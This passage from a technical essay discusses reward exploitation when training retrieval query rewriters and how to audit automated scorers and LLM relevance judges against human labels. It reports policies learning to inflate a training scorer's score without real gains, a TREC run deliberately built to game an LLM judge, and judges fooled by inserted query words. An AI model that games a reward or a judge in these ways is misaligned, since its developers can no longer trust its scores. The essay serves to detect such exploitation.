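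When the panel and the strong verifier disagreed, it isn't clear which was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with human experts on a separate set of answers. For agreement with the experts, the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the strong verifier's new credits, but some of those rejections may be mistakes. The weak verifier, however, scored lower than every panel model. Each configuration was trained only once, so the study can't show how much the curves would vary between runs.

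A second finding, which matters more for retrieval, is that the panel's preference reversed when the judges couldn't see the criteria. In the strong-verifier medical run, they preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they had the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded correctness or leaving something out. A better verifier can't fix this, because the reward measures the wrong thing, and a second verifier with the same criteria won't reveal it.

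The study also tested a warning sign that needs no second scorer. The policy wrote answers with the criteria in its prompt, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the criteria. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four runs. However, it requires written criteria for the reward, which a retriever doesn't have.

### What carries over to retrievers

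The exploitation rate would be easy to adapt to query rewriters. At each checkpoint, the developer would take the questions where the training scorer rates the new rewrite above the previous one, and compute the share where a held-out scorer disagrees. No one reported this rate for the query rewriters described so far, so we don't know whether it would rise as it did with the weak verifier. RetPO's tests with other retrievers covered only finished policies.

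All of RetPO's tests counted the same marked passages as correct, whichever retriever ran the search, just as every panel model applied the same incomplete rubric.

The closest evidence on changing the retriever comes from policies that rewrite documents instead of queries. Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to turn images of pages into text that a retriever would rank well. They trained one version with a small Qwen retriever and another with a small OpenAI one, then tested both with four retrievers. The first row gives NDCG@5 times 100, and the others give the change from it:

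| Rewriting policy | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | OpenAI small | OpenAI large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.53 | 56.25 | 53.33 | 57.03 |
| Trained with Qwen 0.6B | +4.82 | +1.40 | −1.14 | +0.71 |
| Trained with OpenAI small | −1.01 | −0.30 | +4.32 | +1.53 |

About a third of the gain carried over to the larger retriever from the same company. With the other company's retrievers, the average change was −0.4. A developer who checked the first policy only with Qwen 4B would conclude that it had learned something general, while one who used OpenAI's small retriever would conclude that it had not.

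The missing gain doesn't prove that the policies exploited errors. The retriever used in training did rank the pages that the benchmark marks as relevant higher, so the improvement is real for people who use that retriever. Rerunning the search with a different retriever tests whether what a policy learned transfers, not whether the results are good.

A gain that transfers to a second scorer can still come from exploitation. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to compete for the top rank by rewriting a passage. A retriever ranked several versions, and the highest- and lowest-ranked ones were used for DPO. The competitors all started from the same passage, which people had already judged highly relevant, so much of what the models learned was probably how to raise a retriever's score rather than how to make the passage more relevant. Yet the paper reports that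 the models were also effective with rankers not used in their training. A trick learned from one retriever may therefore work on another.

### Why two scorers share errors

Machine translation has the best evidence that a second scorer can be wrong in the same way. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for tuning a system with a metric and then evaluating it with the same metric or a related one. In one experiment, a model wrote 20 translations of each sentence and a metric picked the best. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics trained to predict human ratings. BLEU and chrF count overlapping words and characters. These are their scores for English to Chinese:

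| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's default output | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Highest by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Highest by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each neural metric gave its highest score to the translations it had picked, while scores on the overlap metrics fell. The researchers also compared individual sentences and found a problem that the averages hid. Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET's scores relative to chrF, though by less than choosing by COMET did. In the other language pairs, each neural metric's scores rose when the other metric chose the translations. The two metrics' scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75.

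This can distort a ranking, as happened in a 2024 translation contest. One system, Tower-v2, used COMET to choose its outputs. The organizers' automatic ranking, based on two other neural metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, put Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs, but human evaluators did not rank it first in all of them.

Replacing the neural metrics with a simpler one did not solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric matched human comparisons between this system and the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET scored 0.828, even though the system had used COMET to select its outputs, and three other neural metrics scored about 0.82. The overlap metric chrF, which has less in common with COMET, scored only 0.60.

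Language-model judges share errors as well. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked six models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarized. Each matched the human label for 70% to 74% of the summaries. Two such models with independent errors would agree with each other about 60% of the time. The two strongest reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed 89% of the time, so both must have differed from the human label on more than a fifth of the summaries. Some of those labels may be wrong, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

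The rubric study hints at a similar problem. The weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions. The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. If weak and strong verifiers fail in the same ways, the panel may share some of those failures, and requiring unanimous rejection would miss them.

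### How much a shared error hides

The best-of-16 example shows the size of the effect. There, the winning rewrite has a score of 2.50, made up of 1.25 of quality and 1.25 of error. Now let a second scorer rate the winner. Its errors have the same spread as the first scorer's and a correlation of $\rho$ with them, so on average it repeats a fraction $\rho$ of the first scorer's error:

$$\text{second score}=1.25+\rho\times 1.25$$

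| Error correlation | Training score | Second score | True quality | Gap between scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer gives a score of about 1.87, which overstates the true quality by 50%. The gap between the two scorers is only half of the training scorer's error. Adding more scorers with the same correlation to the training scorer makes their average less noisy but leaves it at about 1.87.

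A developer can't infer the correlation between two scorers' errors from the correlation between their scores, because two good scorers will agree just by being right. In this example, where quality and error have equal variance, scorers with independent errors have a correlation of 0.5, and an error correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.75, which is the figure for COMET and BLEURT. But if quality had three times the variance of error, scorers with independent errors would also have a correlation of 0.75. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs labels that are closer to the truth than either scorer's.

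### Designing a held-out scorer for retrieval

To find out whether users get better results, the developer should keep the deployed retriever and have the second scorer rate the passages it returns for each rewrite. Rerunning the search with another retriever shows whether a rewrite would work with a different retriever. The second scorer should read the user's original question, not the rewrite. Otherwise, a rewrite that changes the question, for example by adding a wrong guess at the answer, could get a high score for passages that match the changed question.

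The held-out scorer should differ from the training scorer in both architecture and training data. A different architecture alone isn't enough. In the tests on short documents and early answers, the multi-vector retriever ColBERTv2 failed about as often as the best single-vector ones. Many retrievers and rerankers also learned from MS MARCO, and the bias toward machine-written text seems to come from that training. These are some combinations and the errors that they would probably share:

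| Training scorer | Held-out scorer | Errors they would probably share |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever trained on MS MARCO | Another dense retriever trained on MS MARCO | Favoring short documents, early answers and machine-written text |
| Dense retriever trained on MS MARCO | BM25 | Favoring literal matches with the query |
| BM25 | Reranker trained on MS MARCO | Favoring literal matches, possibly through the BM25 results used in its training data |
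| Any scorer that uses gold passages | Any scorer that uses the same gold passages | Counting good unmarked passages as misses |

BM25 has no training data and is easy to inspect, but it would have been a poor held-out scorer for CoRe's hedged rewrites because it also tends to give longer queries higher scores. A reranker that reads the original question with the returned passage would be a better choice, if the developer can find one with different training data.

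*ECPO* (2026) describes a method for training a model to rank candidates and cite evidence. One of its held-out evaluators has no learned component and scores the cited evidence with a different formula from the reward's. The researchers calibrated it on deliberately corrupted training examples, without using the policy's outputs, the rewards or any test labels. A retrieval developer could similarly delete the answer sentence from passages that answer a question and check that the held-out scorer gives the altered passages lower scores.

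The held-out scorer must also not be used to choose the checkpoint, the prompt or the reward's settings. If a developer evaluates 16 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest held-out score, the best-of-16 calculation applies again, this time to the held-out scorer's errors. The chosen checkpoint's score will be too high, and the developer will have no independent scorer left to detect the error. *Search-G1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to search, fixes each checkpoint before the final evaluation and never uses the held-out test metrics to select one. Gehrmann argues more generally for keeping reward models separate from evaluation metrics, although the two can share methods.

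This creates a practical problem, because a held-out score is most useful for deciding when to stop training, and stopping at its peak means using it to choose a checkpoint. A developer who does this needs two additional scorers, one to decide when to stop and another that stays unused until the end. The final scorer should not share the errors of the other two.

Finally, the developer should record both scores throughout training, since a single comparison at the end can't show when they diverged. Raw scores from different scorers aren't comparable, so the developer should first divide each by its standard deviation on the starting policy's rewrites. The held-out score normally rises less than the training score. In the best-of-16 model, the held-out gain is half the training gain if the errors are independent and three quarters if their correlation is 0.5. This ratio stays the same however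 hard the developer selects, so a ratio that falls as training continues suggests something more than random error. A held-out score that falls while the training score rises is a stronger warning. Even if the ratio stays steady, the policy may still be exploiting an error that both scorers share.

The exploitation rate also needs a baseline. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, and the training scorer prefers the newer one's rewrite for some questions by chance. In the same model, a held-out scorer with independent errors would disagree on a third of those questions. With an error correlation of 0.5, it would disagree on 23%. The training scorer is wrong on a quarter of those questions in both cases, so the lower disagreement rate doesn't mean it is more accurate. The developer can estimate this baseline by comparing two sets of rewrites from the starting policy, and has reason for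 concern only if the exploitation rate rises well above it.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that could be adapted to find the suspicious rewrites. They train a small model to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations from systems that COMET did not influence. They then replace the actual score with the prediction for the system that did use COMET. The correction hardly improved agreement with the human comparisons overall, from 0.8277 to 0.8278, and helped slightly more among the best systems, from 0.678 to 0.685. For a retriever, the same kind of model would be more useful for choosing which rewrites to read than for correcting scores. The developer would fit it on the starting policy's rewrites and then read those whose training score is far above the prediction.

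All these comparisons need more than one training run. *Search-G1* treats the run, not the question, as the unit of replication, and reports four runs. Testing on more questions makes one policy's score more precise, but it doesn't show whether the same exploit would appear in another run.

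## Checking automated relevance labels against people

A developer needs human judgments to find out how many errors two scorers share. Search researchers usually get them from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since 2024, TREC has also tested whether a language model can make these judgments. The results suggest that model labels are much more reliable for ranking whole search systems than for judging single queries, and that they become less reliable once developers build systems around the judge.

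### How TREC judges relevance

Teams run their search systems on the same queries and submit ranked lists, called runs. The organizers pool the top results from many runs, and an assessor grades every document in the pool. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the classic procedure, in which the assessor is the person who thought up the query and so knows what it was meant to find. Grading the documents for a typical search task takes about six trained contractors two to four weeks.

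*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared this procedure with automated judging in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from passages that a search system finds. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs for 301 queries. The queries came from recent Bing logs, so GPT-4o, which did the automated judging, was unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training.

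NIST's assessors graded the pooled passages for 27 of the queries, about 330 per query, from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and answers it). GPT-4o graded the same passages using UMBRELA, an open-source version of Bing's labelling method.

The researchers compared the two rankings of the runs using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With each run's NDCG@20 averaged over all 27 queries, tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on only 5% or 6% of pairs. When the runs were ranked on one query at a time, the average tau was 0.55, which means the rankings disagreed on about 22% of pairs.

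The lower figure is the relevant one for preference labels, since each of them rests on a single query.

Agreement on individual passages was even weaker. The assessors graded 48% of passages above 0, while GPT-4o graded 68% above 0. When GPT-4o gave a passage the top grade, the assessors did too only about 30% of the time, and more often gave it a 2. No second assessor graded the same passages, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement would also occur between two people.

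The human assessors probably made some of the errors. For a query about why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast", GPT-4o marked a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage as not relevant, but an assessor gave it the top grade. The assessors had picked their queries from the Bing list, so they had to guess what the user meant, as anyone auditing a search log does.

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for comparing whole runs. Two months earlier, Soboroff, one of the co-authors, had argued against replacing them.

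### The objections

Soboroff's main argument is that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem". A model that grades passages is predicting relevance, just as a search system does. If the model's grades are used as the answer key, no system can score higher than the model itself. A better system loses points when it finds a good passage that the model fails to recognize. The hospital leaflet in the ibuprofen example lost for the same reason.

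Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also impose a ceiling, since a second assessor's judgments would score less than perfectly against the first's. But that ceiling is human performance, which search systems are supposed to match. Soboroff also accepts that model labels may be useful as noisy training data, so the argument is mainly about evaluation.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, went back to the 2024 data. They pointed out that very weak runs are easy to tell apart and raise tau for everyone. They also simulated circularity, which arises when the same judge is part of both the search system and the evaluation. To do this, they reordered every run's passages by UMBRELA's grades and then scored the new runs with both sets of labels:

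| Runs compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All, as submitted | 0.89 | 5–6% |
| Top 60, as submitted | 0.84 | 8% |
| Top 20, as submitted | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 60, reordered by UMBRELA | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20, reordered by UMBRELA | 0.44 | 28% |
| Top 5, reordered by UMBRELA | −0.40 | 70% |

The low figures for the best runs are weaker evidence against the automated labels than they appear. The best runs have similar scores, so two panels of people would also disagree more often about their order, though nobody measured how much more often. The last row covers only ten pairs. Reordering every run by the same grades also makes the runs more alike, which would lower tau under any labels.

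After the reordering, twelve runs had an NDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors' labels. A developer who saw only the automated scores would think the rankings were nearly perfect.

Clarke and Dietz also describe a run they entered to show that the automated evaluation could be gamed. They pooled the results of 15 preliminary runs, graded them with GPT-4o, and used model judgments to choose the final order. The run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the assessors'. They didn't use UMBRELA's prompt, so a system can be tuned to a judge without access to the exact judge.

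### Inserted query words

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, found that many of the passages models had wrongly marked as relevant contained the query's words but not an answer. To test for this error, they made passages of 100 random English words, inserted the query at a random point, and asked nine models to grade them. The correct grade for every passage was 0, but with a basic prompt GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of them.

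GPT-4o resisted this test much better, and newer models may do even better. Most models had more trouble with real passages that people had judged not relevant. When the researchers added the query to those passages, GPT-4 usually raised the grade only to 1.

The ordinary agreement figures didn't reveal that the inserted words could fool the models. Most of the larger models, including some that were often fooled, agreed with NIST's assessors about as well as people agreed with each other in earlier studies. These figures average over the passages in the sample, few of which are built to exploit the judge.

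This matters when the training scorer is BM25, because a policy that learns to retrieve passages full of matching words could score well with both BM25 and a model judge that favors literal matches. Such a judge would make a poor held-out scorer. Before relying on a judge, the developer can run the same test with only a few hundred irrelevant passages, each scored with and without the query inserted.

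However, model judges can err in either direction. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the study behind Bing's method, compared a model with TREC assessors on 3,000 query-document pairs. The assessors agreed with 94% of the model's "relevant" labels but 68% of its "not relevant" ones. Alaofi and colleagues, using GPT-4 with a basic prompt, found the opposite, with agreement on 56% of "relevant" labels and 92% of "not relevant" ones.

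Part of the difference comes from the samples. About two thirds of the documents in the Bing study were relevant, compared with one third of the passages in the other study. If the Bing model made errors at the same rates on a sample with one third relevant, only about 80% of its "relevant" labels would be right. An agreement figure from someone else's data can therefore be misleading even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

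### Where the dispute stands

Defenders of model judges can fairly point out that reordering runs by UMBRELA's grades also improved the runs' scores under the assessors' labels, so the grades contain real information about relevance. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an early paper that warned about circularity, also suggested that it might not arise, because the judge may be too expensive to use as a search system or may have information that the search system lacks.

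The cost argument has weakened. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of image-caption search, used OpenAI's o3 to label 6,554 pairs for about $6. TREC teams now also put judges inside their systems. The title of *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) lists "ensemble judging" as part of the team's entry.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, examined how GPT-4's labels affect research conclusions, using five years of an earlier TREC track. Some runs moved more than 40 places in the rankings. On NDCG, with equal numbers of queries, 36% to 67% of the pairs of runs that didn't differ significantly under human labels did under GPT-4's. But GPT-4 and the human assessors had labelled different queries. Two sets of human labels on different queries would also give different significance results, and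 the study didn't measure how often.

The most recent large comparison is in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The queries were longer, assessors judged 22 of them, and several newer models did the automated grading together. The same two runs came first and second by both sets of labels. Among the assessors' top 20 runs, the published NDCG@30 scores from the two sets of labels put 18 of the 190 pairs in opposite orders. That is about 9%, much better than the 24% in 2024, but the labels still disagreed on 11 of the 45 pairs in the top ten.

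Individual judgments remained difficult to automate. The track also invited teams to submit their own automated relevance labels, and the best of the 36 submissions had an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors. The remainder isn't all error, because it includes ties, which the track counts separately from disagreements.

Results also vary by task. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports taus of 0.68 and 0.87 for the same kind of judge on two tasks about the trustworthiness of news.

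Some of the critics, including Clarke and Dietz, now accept a limited role for model judges. They wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) with Craswell, a co-author of the 2024 TREC study, and others. The paper advises against using a judge to evaluate systems that contain it or a close relative. It also recommends that researchers report agreement on individual labels and repeat the comparison with people as new systems appear. This advice suits a retriever's preference labels well because the policy is by design built around its judge.

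### What 80% agreement means

To audit preference labels, people compare the two outputs in a sample of pairs, and the developer counts how often they choose the same winner as the scorer. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Suppose the developer shows the results from the two rewrites as A and B in random order, and people and the scorer each choose A half the time. Chance agreement is then $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.5$. If they agree on 80% of pairs, $\kappa=(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$.

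With 400 pairs, the standard error of the 80% is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/400}=0.02$, so the 95% interval is about 76% to 84%. For kappa, the interval is about 0.52 to 0.68. Researchers often leave such intervals out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Kappa matters more when the labels are unbalanced, as relevance grades usually are. If two judges each mark 90% of passages as not relevant, their expected agreement by chance is 82%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is −0.11, and there is no passage that both mark as relevant.

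Neither number shows whether the errors follow a pattern. In an audit of 400 pairs with 80% agreement, people reject 80 labels. If the scorer picked the longer rewrite in about 40 of those, length probably isn't the problem. If it picked the longer one in 70, the policy will learn to write longer rewrites. The developer should repeat this count for every feature the policy controls, such as added names, repeated terms and guessed answers.

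### Running the audit

Judges should see the user's original question, any earlier conversation and the passages each rewrite retrieved. They shouldn't see the scores, the label or which policy wrote which rewrite. It's also better to hide the rewrites, since a fluent rewrite may make its results look better. Judges should be able to call a tie.

Hiding the label matters because people tend to go along with it. Dietz and colleagues cite several experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first often adopted it, even when it was wrong. The same effect may be present in the 2024 TREC study. On 30 other queries, assessors saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them, and the average tau per query was 0.72, compared with 0.55 when the grades were hidden. The queries were different, so this isn't a clean test, but higher agreement after people see the grades doesn't show that the grades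 are right.

If people have to review labels instead of making their own, Dietz and colleagues suggest flipping some labels on purpose to find assessors who have stopped checking and so miss the flipped ones.

At least two people should judge some of the same pairs, because the scorer's agreement with a person should be compared with how often people agree with each other. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of pairs and make independent errors at the same rate. Each is then right about 89% of the time, so even a perfect scorer would agree with either judge on only 89% of pairs. A scorer that agrees with one judge 80% of the time would be about as accurate as a person. A majority vote of three such judges would be right about 96% of the time, so it is a better reference for pairs where the answer matters most.

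The sample should include pairs with small and large score gaps. Pairs with small gaps usually have more errors, but systematic errors do the most harm in pairs with large gaps, which pass margin filters. The sample should also cover the main types of query, such as first questions, follow-ups, rare technical terms and questions about named people. UMBRELA's much lower tau on single queries suggests that agreement can vary a lot between queries.

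If the audit over-represents some groups, the developer has to weight the results by each group's share of the training data. Suppose 80% of training pairs have a narrow gap and 20% a wide one, and the audit takes 200 of each. If people agree with 70% of the narrow labels and 90% of the wide ones, the simple average is 80%, but agreement over the training data is $0.8\times70\%+0.2\times90\%=74\%$. Each group also needs enough pairs, because with 100 pairs and 80% agreement, the 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points.

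### Auditing the trained policy's pairs

An audit before training covers only what the starting policy writes, and training changes what the policy writes. Suppose the scorer agrees with people on 81% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs in which one rewrite lists several possible intents, as CoRe's did. If the starting policy produces such a pair 2% of the time, overall agreement is 80%, and an audit of 400 pairs contains about eight of them. If the trained policy produces them 60% of the time, agreement falls to 56% and kappa falls from 0.6 to 0.13, even though the scorer is the same.

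UMBRELA's labels agreed well with people's across the runs as a whole, but they ranked one run designed around model judgments fifth, while the assessors' labels ranked it 28th. The overall agreement was almost no guide to how well UMBRELA would judge that run. Agreement can also change for reasons unrelated to training. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* found that o3 was close to an extra annotator on one set of images, although not a replacement for one. On another set, it was stricter and rejected about a third of the pairs that the expert had accepted.

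The developer should therefore audit again after training, with new pairs from the trained policy. Vanguard's experts graded 100 rewrites before training but none from the trained policy. Some pairs should compare the trained policy's rewrite with the starting policy's for the same question, to show whether training helped. Others should compare two rewrites from the trained policy, since the next round of training will use pairs like those. A system that retrains every week, as TikTok's does, needs a small audit of each new model, or at least audits at regular intervals.

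### Correcting a win rate with a small audit

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of automated labels with a small number of human ones. It measures the scorer's average error on the pairs that people have judged and subtracts that error from the automated result:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs with only an automated label, and $n$ is the number with both an automated label and a human one. For each pair, $f$ is 1 if the scorer gives the trained policy's rewrite the higher score and 0 if it gives the starting policy's rewrite the higher score. $y$ is defined the same way, using people's preferences instead of the scorer's output.

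Suppose the trained policy wins 62% of 10,000 pairs according to the scorer. On 400 audited pairs, people give it a win rate 7 points lower than the scorer does on the same pairs. The corrected estimate is $62-7=55\%$.

The precision depends on how often people and the scorer disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the audited pairs, the 95% interval is about ±4.4 points, or 50.6% to 59.4%. The 400 human judgments alone would give ±4.9 points, so the 10,000 automated labels add about as much information as 84 more human judgments. If they disagree on only 10% of pairs, the interval shrinks to ±3.2 points. At 30%, it grows to ±5.4 points, and the developer would do better to use the human judgments alone.

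The method requires that the audited pairs be a random sample of the same population as the 10,000, or that the developer know each pair's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. An audit from before training doesn't meet this condition. If the scorer overrated the starting policy's rewrites by 7 points but overrates the trained policy's by 15, the corrected estimate would be 55% when the true win rate is 47%, and training would appear to have improved the results when it made them worse. Leaving out difficult queries, or pairs on which the judges gave no answer, can also bias the estimate.

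The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it can't repair the training data.

### What human judges miss

The corrected figure is an estimate of what these judges would say about all the pairs, so it includes their mistakes. Alaofi and colleagues note that word matches influence people as well as models, and that assessors shift their standards as they work, because a passage may seem very relevant until they see a better one. Showing each judge the pairs in a different random order prevents this shift from favoring one policy, but doesn't make individual judgments more consistent.

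People also reward style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations of only 0.65 and 0.68 between rankings of eight language models by public votes and two benchmarks that mostly have known answers. Eight models is a small sample, and voters may reasonably care about things the benchmarks leave out. Model judges were no better at ignoring style. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, making a model's answers sarcastic lowered its score by 96%, while changing an important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%.

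Judges can give credit to a good passage that nobody had marked, such as the hospital leaflet, which no test with gold passages can do. But they see only the passages that the two rewrites retrieved, so they can't tell when both missed the best passage in the collection. For retrieval, this is the most serious gap. Judges may also accept a confident passage that is wrong or out of date. For medical or financial questions, the audit needs people who know the subject or have time to check. A test with live users can't replace them, because users may not notice the error either.
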